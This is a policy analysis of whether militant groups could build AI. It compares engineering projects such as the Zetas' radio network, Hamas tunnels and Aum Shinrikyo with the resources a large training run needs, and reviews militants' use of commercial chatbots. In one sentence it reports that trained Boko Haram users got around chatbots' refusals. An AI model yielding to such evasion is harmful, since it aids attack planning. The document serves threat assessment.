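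The man in charge, Jose Luis Del Toro Estrada, owned a small shop in McAllen, Texas, that sold two-way radios and installed car alarms. He may have been a trained engineer or self-taught. He employed a team of specialists to program equipment, maintain the system and research new technology. Most of the equipment was sold commercially, and commercial software let him manage thousands of handsets remotely. When soldiers raided a house in the state of Coahuila, they found networked laptops, 63 digital radios and a computer for controlling remote transmitters.

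Estimates of the cost are rough. Popular Science says the cartel probably spent tens of millions of dollars. AP's *Mexico's cartels build own national radio system* (2011) reports that Del Toro Estrada's plea agreement mentions only millions of dollars' worth of legally available equipment. The cartel could have afforded either, since the investigation that led to his arrest in 2008 also uncovered $90 million in cash.

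If the higher figure is right, the network cost about as much as the final training run of a GPT-4-scale model. But the cartel paid for it in small pieces over several years, so its leaders never had to give a technician $38 million and wait for results. The boss of each smuggling territory bought the towers and signal boosters for his own area and the radios for his own men, and he could use his part of the network as soon as it was working.

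Officials disagree about whether the cartel had one network or several. American officials told AP that a single network ran from the United States border down the Gulf coast into Guatemala. A Mexican military official said that troops had found a series of local systems, which technical limitations had kept the cartel from connecting. Both accounts could be true of different years. Del Toro Estrada had been under arrest for about three years when the army and marines began their big seizures in 2011, and the links between regions may have depended on him most. The Mexican account deserves some weight, because the most impressive claims about the network come largely from American prosecutors and from a former official who now runs an intelligence consulting firm.

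The Zetas' network was also simpler to build than its size suggests. An analyst in KCUR's *Mexico Busts Drug Cartels' Private Phone Networks* (2011) called such networks relatively easy to build, although the Zetas still needed engineers and technicians. Other criminal groups, including the Sinaloa cartel, had similar but smaller networks. InSight Crime's *The Zetas Take to the Air* describes the encryption as basic and suggests that the authorities could have listened in more easily than on a commercial phone network.

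Even so, the network did what the cartel wanted. Lookouts with radios warned of approaching soldiers, and bosses used it to track shipments and direct gunmen. Halverson (2016) writes in *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* that it gave the Zetas an operational edge and lasted six years despite opposition from the government and rival cartels.

The cartel radio network lasted partly because it was easy to repair. Small Wars Journal's *Mexican Cartel Operational Note No. 1* (2011) records a seizure by Mexican marines in Veracruz in September 2011. By early December, the army said it had taken at least 167 antennas, 155 signal boosters and 1,446 radios. But a soldier in the border city of Nuevo Laredo told AP that when troops took down an antenna, a new one quickly went up. According to Popular Science, the system could probably route messages around a missing tower.

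### Engineers who disappeared

The Zetas may have used kidnapping to replace Del Toro Estrada. In January 2009, a few months after the raids, kidnappers took Jose Antonio, an engineer at the construction company ICA Fluor Daniel. Boing Boing's *Kidnapped radio engineers forced to build comms networks for the Zetas* (2012) reports that after his family contacted the authorities, two Zetas visited the family with a man who claimed to work for the company. The visitors offered to help, which the family understood as a warning to drop the matter. Police later arrested the cartel members, but Jose Antonio never came back.

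That June, gunmen took nine technicians of the phone company Nextel from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo at night. Popular Science counts at least 27 other missing engineers and specialists, from employers including IBM and the state oil company Pemex.

None of the nine had returned to describe what happened to them. The evidence that they worked on the network is indirect: their occupations, and the network's continued operation without its designer. KCUR reports that the Zetas apparently got at least some of their expertise through kidnapping, while Popular Science calls it a possibility. Coercion is therefore a plausible source of skilled labor, but this evidence doesn't show how well it worked.

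Coercion would suit radio repair much better than training a large AI model. A guard who knows nothing about radio can tell within minutes whether a repaired transmitter works, but he couldn't tell whether a captive had chosen good settings for a three-month training run. A captive who wanted to ruin the run could do it with what looked like an honest mistake. Training also needs dozens of people who argue with each other about what is going wrong, which frightened prisoners are unlikely to do.

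### Tunnels under Gaza

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that took control of Gaza in 2007, completed the largest construction project of the armed groups in this section. After a war with Israel in May 2021, its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, said that it had more than 300 miles of tunnels and that Israel had destroyed only 20% of them. FDD's *10 Things to Know About Hamas Tunnels* (2023) compares this with the Israeli military's reported figure of over 60 miles destroyed, which is 20% of 300. The match is limited confirmation, because both the Israeli military and Sinwar had reason to give a large number, and Sinwar may have based his on the Israeli one.

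The available cost figures concern a smaller set of tunnels that crossed into Israel. START's *Intern team authors peer-reviewed journal article on Hamas* puts their number at more than 30. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, says about three dozen likely cost over $2 million each, which makes more than $70 million in total. The Embassy of Israel's *Hamas' terror tunnels* adds that one tunnel could take a year or more to build and use up to 500 tons of concrete. The embassy and The Daily Signal, which is sympathetic to Israel, both had an interest in making the tunnels sound formidable, so the true total may be lower, but it was still a large investment for a poor territory.

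START's researchers found that the tunnels had brought only limited success in attacking Israeli forces. Hamas also used its tunnels to move weapons, store supplies and train fighters. The tunnel-warfare scholar Daphné Richemond-Barak told Bergen (2023) that tunnels neutralize the military capability of a more sophisticated enemy. Digging them takes a lot of time and labor, but a group that governs territory can organize the labor. It can also use each finished tunnel while it digs the next.

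### Groups with a state behind them

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, has tunnels too, and Richemond-Barak was especially struck by those near the Israeli border because the diggers had to cut through hard rock. But Hezbollah's reputation for technical skill depends mainly on its rockets and missiles, most of which came from elsewhere. Its leader at the time, Hassan Nasrallah, said publicly in 2016 that its money, weapons and rockets came from Iran.

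It is harder to tell which weapons the Houthis, who have held Yemen's capital since 2014, built themselves. They claim to make many of the missiles and drones they have fired at Saudi Arabia, Israel and ships in the Red Sea, but some of their early missiles came from captured Yemeni army stocks. United Nations investigators examined the remains of missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 2017 and traced them to Iran, which denied supplying them. Conflict Armament Research concluded that a drone the Houthis had presented as their own was an Iranian design.

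Both groups have shown that they can hide, move, maintain and fire complicated weapons while a stronger enemy bombs them, which many regular armies would struggle to do. But the range of a Houthi missile is mostly evidence of what Iran can do, because the hardest parts of the work required Iran's universities, factories and test sites. Likewise, if a group ran an AI model it got from a sponsor, that would be little evidence that the group could train one. Whether a sponsor might supply the computing power instead is a separate question.

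### Which advantages carry over to AI

Ackerman's *Comparative Analysis of VNSA Complex Engineering Efforts* (2016) credits some violent non-state actors (VNSAs) with "genuinely impressive feats of engineering". The groups that built things themselves mostly improved them in steps. They could try a version, see quickly whether it worked, and tolerate losing it. They also bought many of the parts on the open market.

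Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, describe a related pattern with consumer products. An armed group tries a new technology and usually does badly with it. Companies then improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group learns to use the better version and succeeds more often until governments and companies find countermeasures. Gartenstein-Ross and his colleagues warn against dismissing early attempts as failures, because a group may be learning from them, but they don't claim that every group follows this path.

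A team can learn by training small models before attempting a large one. A trial with one-hundredth of the compute of a GPT-4-scale run would take about 140,000 chip-hours and cost around $380,000 at the October price, slightly less than al-Qaeda spent on the September 11 plot. The team would also get quick feedback, which Aum's biologists lacked. During training, the software continually measures how well the model predicts text, and the team can run standard tests on each saved version. Much of the necessary software is free.

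The early stages of training a large model give a group nothing it can use. By contrast, a poor mortar could still hit a barracks, and a single antenna could warn of a patrol, so the people paying for these projects saw some benefit long before the work was finished. A small, mediocre language model is useless to a group that can download a much better one for free. A large run that stops halfway leaves working weights, but the result is probably worse than a free model. Leaders would have to keep paying through every stage in the hope of a benefit that comes only after the last and most expensive one. Some faults also appear only when the model is trained at full size.

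Repeated failures in training would also be expensive. A smuggler who lost a $10 million vessel could recover the money with the next cargo, which might bring in $100 million on delivery. A failed training run at GPT-4 scale could cost $38 million, and even a successful one would not immediately bring in income comparable to the smuggler's.

Buying the equipment would be harder than it was for the Zetas. Their local bosses could each get a modest number of radios and antennas for their own territory, and losing one supplier or city did not stop the others. A GPT-4-scale run needs 6,400 chips together for three months, either from one willing supplier or in a cluster the group builds itself. The Zetas could put up more antennas after Mexican troops seized well over a hundred in several states, but one raid on a building full of chips would end the run.

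## Militant groups today: their money and their use of AI

Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's branch in Somalia, has the best-documented income of the jihadist groups active today. *Al-Shabaab revenue hits $200m annually, report finds* (Mataan, 2025) cites an estimate from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the group takes in $100 million to $200 million a year, through a revenue system that rivals the Somali state's. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research institute within the US Defense Department, also puts the figure at up to $200 million. Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab rakes $100 million annually, supports groups outside Somalia* reports a lower US Treasury figure of $100 million. The group spent $24 million of that on weapons, about twice the regular budget of the Islamic State's arms workshops. The three estimates may share sources, so their rough agreement only partly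 confirms them.

Al-Shabaab depends less on territory than the Islamic State did, because it extorts businesses and runs criminal schemes well beyond the areas it controls, according to the Africa Center. A UN panel on Somalia found that the group still earned more than enough from checkpoints and extortion to pay for its war, which suggests a surplus of unknown size. If its leaders could set aside 5% of their income, the share assumed earlier for the Islamic State, they would have $5 million to $10 million a year for a technical project. They could also count on that money for longer than the Islamic State could.

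JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), has shown that a group can also get a large sum at once. According to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), the UN team that monitors sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State traced a $50 million ransom from JNIM to al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly what al-Qaeda spent in a year before September 11. But a group can't count on another ransom that large, and JNIM also has to pay for its war in Mali.

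The Islamic State's finances are harder to estimate now that it no longer rules cities. *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary by Hong Kong's Chu Hai College of the UN team's findings up to June 2026, describes a network weakened by the deaths of its leaders. The Islamic State and al-Qaeda both rely heavily on local extortion, taxes and ransoms, and they increasingly move money by cryptocurrency as well as hawala. The summary gives no financial totals for the Islamic State's core organization or for its African and Afghan branches. In March, the Security Council's sanctions committee added to its list two Iraqis allegedly tied to the group's finances (Security Council Report, 2026).

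| Group | Estimate | Year | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shabaab | $100–200 million a year | 2025 | Combating Terrorism Center, in Mataan | Revenue from taxes, extortion, smuggling, ransoms and money laundering |
| Al-Shabaab | Up to $200 million a year | Undated | Africa Center for Strategic Studies | Annual revenue, upper limit |
| Al-Shabaab | $100 million a year | Undated, probably before 2025 | US Treasury, in Garowe Online | Extortion and support from affiliated businesspeople |
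| JNIM | $50 million | 2026 | UN monitoring team, in FDD | A single ransom, not annual income |
| Islamic State, core and branches | No total | To June 2026 | UN monitoring team, in Chu Hai College | Types of income only |

The table leaves out Hezbollah and the Houthis. Both may well handle far more money than al-Shabaab, but their income would be a poor guide to what they could build, because Iran also gives them things they would otherwise have to buy or make.

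Al-Qaeda may also find ordinary business easier than it used to. Chu Hai College reports that some of its leaders in Afghanistan have received Afghan national identity cards, which the college expects will give them better access to financial systems. An identity card might help someone open a bank account, but it would be much less help in ordering several thousand AI chips.

### What researchers could see online

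Before the summer of 2026, most published evidence of militants using AI concerned propaganda. The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian describe several cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 CSIS brief. Islamic State Khorasan, the Afghan branch, has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. It produced fake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. Two months later, a computer-generated newsreader presented a report on an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. At least one al-Qaeda affiliate has reportedly offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI, along with a guide to using chatbots to radicalize potential recruits.

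Other known uses were just as modest. Militants used language models to translate and transcribe existing material. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, cited reports that the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) used AI to edit videos and written messages, but warned that data on the region were limited. Researchers at Moonshot, an organization that counters online threats (not the Chinese AI laboratory), watched extremists discuss AI on Telegram. DW reported that some were splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

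Most of the evidence was propaganda, partly because militants publish it and researchers can collect it from their desks. A commander who asks a chatbot for advice in a remote camp leaves nothing for researchers to find.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, spent almost a decade studying Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria. She needed that time to get former members to trust her. Her study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, came out on July 10, 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. ADF Magazine reports that it relies on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They came from both rival factions, ISWAP and a group usually called JAS.

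The interviewees said that both factions used AI for attack planning, weapons support, operational security and reviews of past operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists the products the interviewees named: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, the factions were using AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

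Former ISWAP members described repeated visits between 2023 and 2025 by foreign operatives, some with ties to the Islamic State, who trained selected commanders in person. Between 30 and 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across ISWAP's territory attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. Modern Ghana reports that they came from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere. JAS received its training through different jihadist contacts.

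Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working at a solar-powered site, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek report based partly on Al Jazeera's work. The units included engineers and weapons specialists. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answer. The units also managed the factions' paid subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria.

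This is a sensible way to run a scarce service, and it somewhat resembles the Islamic State's use of standard forms and inspectors in its arms workshops. A faction can lose one skilled user and still know how to use the tools. But the unit is a help desk, whose members need to know how to ask a question and judge the answer, which takes much less knowledge than building the model.

The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the factions' fighting, and it doesn't claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. One former fighter said AI had taught his group that it sometimes makes sense to send 20 men instead of 200, which a competent sergeant could also have told him. Another said of AI, "We believe it knows everything", which is stronger evidence that fighters were enthusiastic about AI than that its advice was good. Interviewees also said that trained users could get around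 the products' refusals to answer, but the study did not test whether this still works against the latest safeguards.

Modern Ghana dates the most recent of Juelich's interviews to mid-2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says she conducted them in 2025 and 2026. Either way, much of the testimony concerns models that are now old. Interviews with 27 people also cannot show how common these practices are among other militants, and former members may exaggerate. Still, people from two hostile factions with different foreign contacts described similar units and training, so it is unlikely that they all made it up.

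### Adopters rather than pioneers

Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorists seldom pioneer technology but are often "capable adopters" of it. Failure can destroy a group, and experiments give the authorities more chances to notice it. Few members are elite scientists, and older methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools, not on frontier systems of their own.

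Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what makes a technology attractive to terrorists. They reduce the 19 criteria in two existing checklists to three: what the technology can do, how easily a group can get and use it, and what effect it has. They admit that nobody has tested either checklist against evidence. They argue that terrorists experiment, but rarely at the frontiers of knowledge, and prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and readily available. Chatbots are almost free and easy to use, so they do well on the second criterion.

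The three authors were much less sure that militants had found a serious use for AI. In May 2026 they wrote that uptake had been limited. They cited an unpublished paper in which the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer said that jihadis did not appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. They suggested that jihadis might also fear surveillance, or that movements that value religious authority would distrust an algorithm. They also noted that only 13% of people in Chad had internet access.

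Juelich's findings contradict much of this. By May 2026, about three years had passed since foreign trainers began teaching Boko Haram's commanders to use chatbots, and one of those commanders had mentioned AI's help alongside God's. Keeping the laptops and accounts in one unit also helped the group cope with poor internet access. Although Glazzard and his colleagues published their article two months before her study, and their point about religious authority mainly concerned whether followers would accept AI-made propaganda, militants were evidently doing more with AI than experts could see. Juelich told AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought" (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

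Her findings do support the claim that militants use technology developed by others. Her interviewees named only products from large AI companies, which the factions used through accounts and subscriptions. She describes the group's use of AI as conventional, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University quoted by Modern Ghana, called AI mostly a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do, and thought it less likely to lead to new kinds of attack. Boko Haram's units adopted AI quickly and were well organized, but nothing they did resembled AI development.

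None of these accounts mentions a militant group that has trained a model from scratch, fine-tuned one (trained an existing model further on new examples) or bought AI chips in quantity. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no group has fine-tuned a model, because a small team can do it unnoticed on a few rented machines. American intelligence missed the scope of al-Qaeda's anthrax program even while it was watching Afghanistan. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that no group has carried out a large training run, which would involve thousands of chips, a supplier and several megawatts of electricity.

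Militant groups could certainly fine-tune an existing model. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on May 26, 2026, and they think even mediocre programmers could turn such models into extremist chatbots. Many of these models are altered versions of a much smaller number of originals, so the supply is less varied than it looks. But this also shows that many people who can't train a model can still alter one.

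A state sponsor could give a group more help with AI than a commercial subscription would. Byman and Subrahmanian think Iran may use commercial AI to help its allies produce propaganda, carry out cyberattacks and find vulnerable targets. But they think Iran also has a reason to hold back, because a group with an advanced AI system might develop abilities that its sponsor did not want it to have.

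Some groups have developed technology instead of adopting it. The Provisional IRA developed its own mortars and Colombian traffickers paid to have submarines built, because they could not buy them ready-made. Where a product is on sale, armed groups have usually bought it, as the Islamic State did with drones. The Turkistan Islamic Party, a Uyghur militant group in Afghanistan, has also been investing in drones, but one government told the UN team that the group still cannot manufacture advanced ones, according to Chu Hai College. AI is much easier to get than a mortar or a submarine. As long as militants can share a ChatGPT subscription or download a model for free, their leaders have little reason to pay for a training run.

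## What the cases show about organizational capacity

These armed groups' projects differed in where the specialists worked, who gave them orders and how soon anyone noticed a mistake.

| Project | Sanctuary | Specialists | Who managed them | How failure came to light | What interrupted the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's chemical and biological weapons | Legal protection in Japan for over five years | A few scientists, plus about 100 workers at the plant | Asahara's inner circle, ranked by spiritual progress | Few proper tests before mass production | Two police scares, then raids | Nerve gas from a laboratory, none from the factory; no known biological casualties |
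| Al-Qaeda's anthrax project | Taliban protection for under three years | Two known leads with separate teams | Al-Zawahiri, who kept the teams apart | Unknown | American invasion | No known weapon |
| Islamic State's arms workshops | Captured territory | Over 1,000 production workers; specialists unknown | A central committee and a standards office | Inspectors and daily reports | Loss of Mosul | Probably tens of thousands of rockets and mortar rounds |
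| Islamic State's chemical weapons | Captured territory under air attack | Small teams, one with a veteran of Iraq's state program | The same committee | Tests on prisoners | Air strikes, loss of Mosul | Weak mustard agent |
| Provisional IRA's mortars | Hidden places to work | Unknown | Leaders with weak control over units at first | Rounds missed or failed to explode | Seizures of equipment | About 15 models, still unreliable |
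| Colombian smuggling submarines | Safe havens | Hired and kidnapped builders, number unknown | Traffickers and builders' networks | Vessels failed or the navy caught them | Seizures and arrests | Vessels that carried over 10 tons |
| Zetas' radio network | No protected base known | One designer and a team of unknown size | The designer, with local bosses paying | Radios lost contact | The designer's arrest, mass seizures | A network in most Mexican states |
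| Hamas's tunnels | Control of Gaza | Unknown | Hamas | Unknown | Israeli attacks | Over 300 miles, by its own claim |

How quickly a group could recognize a mistake seems to matter most to whether its project succeeded. IRA members could see where a mortar round had landed, and the Islamic State's inspectors could measure a casing, but Aum's leaders never established whether their toxin worked. Sanctuary does not explain which projects succeeded. Aum had the safest premises of any of these groups but got less from its factory than the Zetas got from antennas that soldiers kept pulling down. The number of specialists may matter more than sanctuary, but it is unknown for most of these projects.

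Scholars have offered several explanations of why such projects fail. Each explanation has some support, and each has a case that it fits badly.

### Secrecy keeps specialists apart

A terrorist group has many of the same management problems as a company. Its leaders have to give money and tasks to people who may want different things and who know more about local conditions. Companies deal with this by keeping accounts, checking on staff and firing people. If a secret organization does the same, it creates records and contacts that the police can use. Jacob Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* examines how groups cope with this problem.

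Marone (2014), reviewing the book, explains that leaders face two trade-offs. Watching spending closely reduces waste but makes the group easier to catch. Staying in close touch with attackers gives leaders control over the targets but also exposes the group. The difficulty of these choices depends on how far members' aims differ from the leaders', how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks help the cause, and how hard the government is hunting the group.

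Shapiro's evidence includes 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups active since 1880. He also used records that American-led forces captured from al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, which are full of reports, personnel forms and arguments over money. Memoirs are self-serving, but Shapiro points out that former terrorists usually play down their quarrels, so the real friction was probably worse than they suggest.

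His argument concerns money and attacks, so applying it to engineering takes a further step. Specialists help one another through the same contacts that a group must restrict to stay secret. Among 20 specialists, there are 190 pairs who might need to talk. If the group divides them into four cells of five and bans contact between cells, only 40 of those pairs can talk. One arrest then exposes four colleagues instead of 19, but the group loses almost 80% of the conversations in which one specialist might have solved another's problem. Most of those conversations would have been useless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

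Al-Zawahiri took secrecy to an extreme by keeping his two anthrax teams unaware of each other. The same caution affected staffing in Aum, whose leaders assigned Murai's wife and a bodyguard to help the chief chemist in the laboratory because they trusted the two.

The Provisional IRA fits the theory worst. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its military operations into cells, set up an internal security squad, trained members to resist interrogation and created a northern command with more specialized roles. According to Marone, Shapiro accepts that this made the IRA more secure and more efficient without a large loss of control, which appears to contradict his framework. Shapiro replies that the IRA had introduced a new "organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare. Marone rightly asks what exactly that means, since almost any exception could be explained away like this. A simpler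 explanation is that the early IRA was badly organized, and a group has to trade efficiency for security only once it has fixed the faults that hurt both.

The Islamic State avoided much of the problem by governing openly. It didn't have to hide its workshops from the people it ruled, so inspectors could visit them and managers could send in daily reports. The drawback was that investigators later entered Mosul and read the forms.

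### Skills that documents leave out

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examines the American and Soviet biological weapons programs and the smaller ones of South Africa and Aum. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that acquiring the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how managers organized the work and on the social setting, and secrecy made it harder for knowledge to spread. She later expanded the article into a book. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains reviews of the book and her reply.

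Her argument relies on tacit knowledge, which she divides into two kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. People could put the first kind into words, but they have to meet before anyone realizes what needs explaining. The second is too complex or too habitual to describe, and a newcomer acquires it only by working with someone for a long time. One influenza study that caused alarm in 2011 took up only eight pages in the journal *Science*, but a large team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years doing the research.

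Organizations can also lose this knowledge. In the early 2000s, after many specialists had retired, the United States had trouble reproducing a material for its Trident missile warheads, and costs rose. Aum lost some of its know-how when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Kathleen Vogel, a close collaborator of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argues that analysts miss such problems because they focus on technical factors and ignore social ones.

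Tacit knowledge matters more in some fields than in others. According to Global Security Newswire, Danzig told reporters that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow written instructions. This fits Aum's record in the laboratory, where the chemist succeeded and the biologists did not. But written instructions did not help at the chemical plant, because nobody there had scaled up a process before.

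The need for tacit knowledge did not stop the Zetas from building a radio network that worked across most of Mexico, even though its designer owned a small radio shop and may have taught himself. Radio is an ordinary trade, in which he could practice by working for customers, and manufacturers want their products to be easy to use. The September 11 pilots similarly paid flight schools to teach them. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle when the only people who have it won't teach it, or when a group can't make enough attempts to acquire it alone.

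### Managers chosen for loyalty

A leader who cannot safely inspect a distant laboratory has a good reason to want a manager who won't steal or talk. But a manager chosen for those traits may judge technical work poorly. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers whom Eden and colleagues brought together, says that the programs in Iraq, South Africa and Aum all picked people for loyalty over relevant qualifications, and that fear influenced their research decisions. Iraq started with reasonably strong scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with members of the ruling Ba'ath Party.

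Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that someone has to tell the leaders what the scientists can and cannot do, and keep money coming for work that has not yet produced anything. General Leslie Groves did this for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, which had to compete for funds and materials even though it was a wartime priority. The American biological weapons program had nobody in this role, and its projects kept stopping and starting. In Aum the job fell to Murai, who ordered 70 tons of nerve gas without working out how a factory could make it.

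The Soviet Union is the hardest case for this explanation. Stalin's favorite biologist, Trofim Lysenko, helped drive out many competent scientists. The secret police and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility, and staff sometimes faked results. The program still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax. Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers, suggests that such a badly run program got results because its size and fragmentation let scientists avoid interference from Moscow.

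Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees. She credits the Soviet Union's existing expertise and a few directors and politicians who worked around the system. She adds that the program wasted enormous resources. In its last two decades it failed to produce the intended genetically engineered weapons, despite a huge expansion. She also points to South Africa, where the program's director was completely free of political and military control and used that freedom to enrich himself. Her reply is fairly convincing, but it implies that a program with enough scientists and money can survive bad management, and no militant group has had the Soviet Union's scientists or money.

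### The damage done by a police visit

Long projects suffer from interruptions even when authorities find nothing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the mere possibility of an inspection or police operation can set a program back badly, particularly while its staff are still learning. Aum dismantled its laboratories twice in about five years because of such scares. If scares came at random at that rate, a group would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for three months, but only about a 45% chance of avoiding one for two years.

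Alexander Montgomery, a third reviewer, objected mischievously that if biological weapons are so difficult, governments might do better to let their enemies waste time and money on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that leaving a group alone gives it the stability it needs to succeed, and that American intelligence has a poor record of judging how far such programs have got. Aum's history only partly supports her first point. The group was left alone for years and used the time badly, but its chemist became much more skilled during the longest quiet period.

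The IRA, the Colombian smugglers and the Zetas don't fit this explanation well, because soldiers and police pursued them for years and their projects continued. Their equipment was easy to replace and spread across many places. When the navy caught one submarine, the builders still knew how to make another. The damage from a raid or seizure therefore depends on how much of the work is in one place and how long it takes to rebuild. Aum was more vulnerable because it had only one plant, which took months to build.

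### Why start something difficult?

Armed groups mostly prefer methods that already work. A government can work on a weapon that may not be ready for ten years, but a militant group can usually do something destructive next week with ordinary explosives and film it for recruits. Egert thinks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley should have given this preference more weight, though she agreed that the effort might not be worth the reward for such groups.

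Aum is the obvious exception. It kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures, but did not start its rifle factory, which copied a proven design, until 1994. Beliefs about difficulty may partly explain this. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara wondered whether such talk from Americans was a trick to waste terrorists' time. Biological weapons were in fact harder to make than that talk suggested.

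A preference for proven methods mostly explains why groups never begin, and is much less useful for judging whether a group that did begin would succeed.

### So many engineers

A shortage of technical graduates does not explain any of this. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog's *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009) found that engineers were three to four times more common among violent Islamists than their share of university students in Islamic countries would predict. Engineering was the most common subject among militants who had been to university. *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), Carnegie's account of a talk by Hertog, puts the share at about 44% of those whose subject was known. IMechE, the British professional body for mechanical engineers, reports that 16.2% of students in general choose engineering.

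The sample consisted of 404 people of 30 nationalities, from nine larger groups and at least a dozen smaller ones. Gambetta and Hertog say that it does not fully represent a varied population of unknown size. People whose education was recorded were probably more prominent than the average fighter. The 44% figure for engineers also excludes everyone whose subject of study was unknown, so it does not imply that a group of 1,000 fighters contains 440 engineers.

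IMechE reports that the research found no evidence that militant groups recruit engineers for their skills. According to Carnegie, Hertog suggested that engineering's prestige might explain graduates' frustration when their countries failed to develop and repressed them. In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog report that engineers are common among Islamist extremists but absent from the violent left, where social science and humanities students are prominent. This difference is evidence against recruitment for technical skill, because left-wing bombers would have needed engineers too.

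Engineers scattered across many countries and more than 20 groups are not a team, because a team has to be in contact, cover the right specialties and have practice working together. An engineer may have studied roads or oil wells, and skills often don't transfer even between neighboring fields. Aum, for example, put a virologist in charge of its work on bacteria. Still, a group with plenty of engineers has people who can read a manual, repair a generator and learn a new trade faster than most, which helps explain the workshops and the drones.

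### Who attempts complex engineering

Gary Ackerman draws his hypotheses from the six case studies of complex engineering efforts by armed groups. He expects a group to attempt such an effort when its situation changes, its existing technology can't cope and it can't get what it needs from outside. These conditions arguably drove the IRA, FARC and the Zetas.

He also lists five traits of the groups most likely to try and to succeed. They take risks, commit substantial resources for a long time, have a specialized research unit in a fairly safe place, persevere after setbacks, and have the necessary expertise or can easily get it.

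Aum had the first four traits to a considerable degree and still failed at its largest project. That suggests that expertise matters more than the other traits, or that the list is missing a sixth, such as honest reporting of bad results. Perseverance is also difficult to use as a predictor. Danzig's team called Aum's return to biological weapons persistence, but it could also be called a failure to learn. Ackerman says that success is not guaranteed and that other researchers still have to confirm his hypotheses. The list is a sensible guide to which groups deserve watching, but it doesn't give the probability that a group will succeed.

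### How much can so few cases prove?

Bleek defends the attention he gives to Aum by saying there are "so few cases on which to base analysis". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory has the same weakness, because the only terrorist group in her book is Aum, which she concedes operated more like a state than most such groups do. She accepts that groups at war or on the run may face obstacles her book did not consider. Egert gives electricity as an example of such an obstacle, since a group would need it continuously for years without attracting notice.

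Eight projects are too few to test five explanations properly. Most of the failures had several causes, and we can't know how Aum would have done with a better manager. Montgomery had wanted the book to include a table comparing its cases on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this risked oversimplifying, because the factors interact in complex ways. She may be right, but a theory is very hard to disprove if all its factors interact.

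Hymans objects that she never clearly defines success. She replies that she means a working weapon able to cause mass casualties, and by that standard South Africa failed. Yet the South African program supplied weapons for assassinations, which was mainly what the people who controlled it wanted. The definition of success also affects how we judge the armed groups. The IRA's mortars were unreliable by an army's standards but met the group's own needs.

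The number of failures alone proves little. Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all sought weapons that could kill on a large scale, and none got a reliable one. If each had had a 50% chance of success, all three would still have failed 12.5% of the time, and with a 60% chance each, about 6% of the time. The record is stronger evidence than the count only because investigators know a good deal about how the groups failed, and the same problems recurred.

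The record might be missing successful secret programs. It is unlikely to be missing a weapon that a group has used, but a group could have one in storage. A group could also have a program that outsiders have largely missed, as they did al-Qaeda's before the invasion of Afghanistan.

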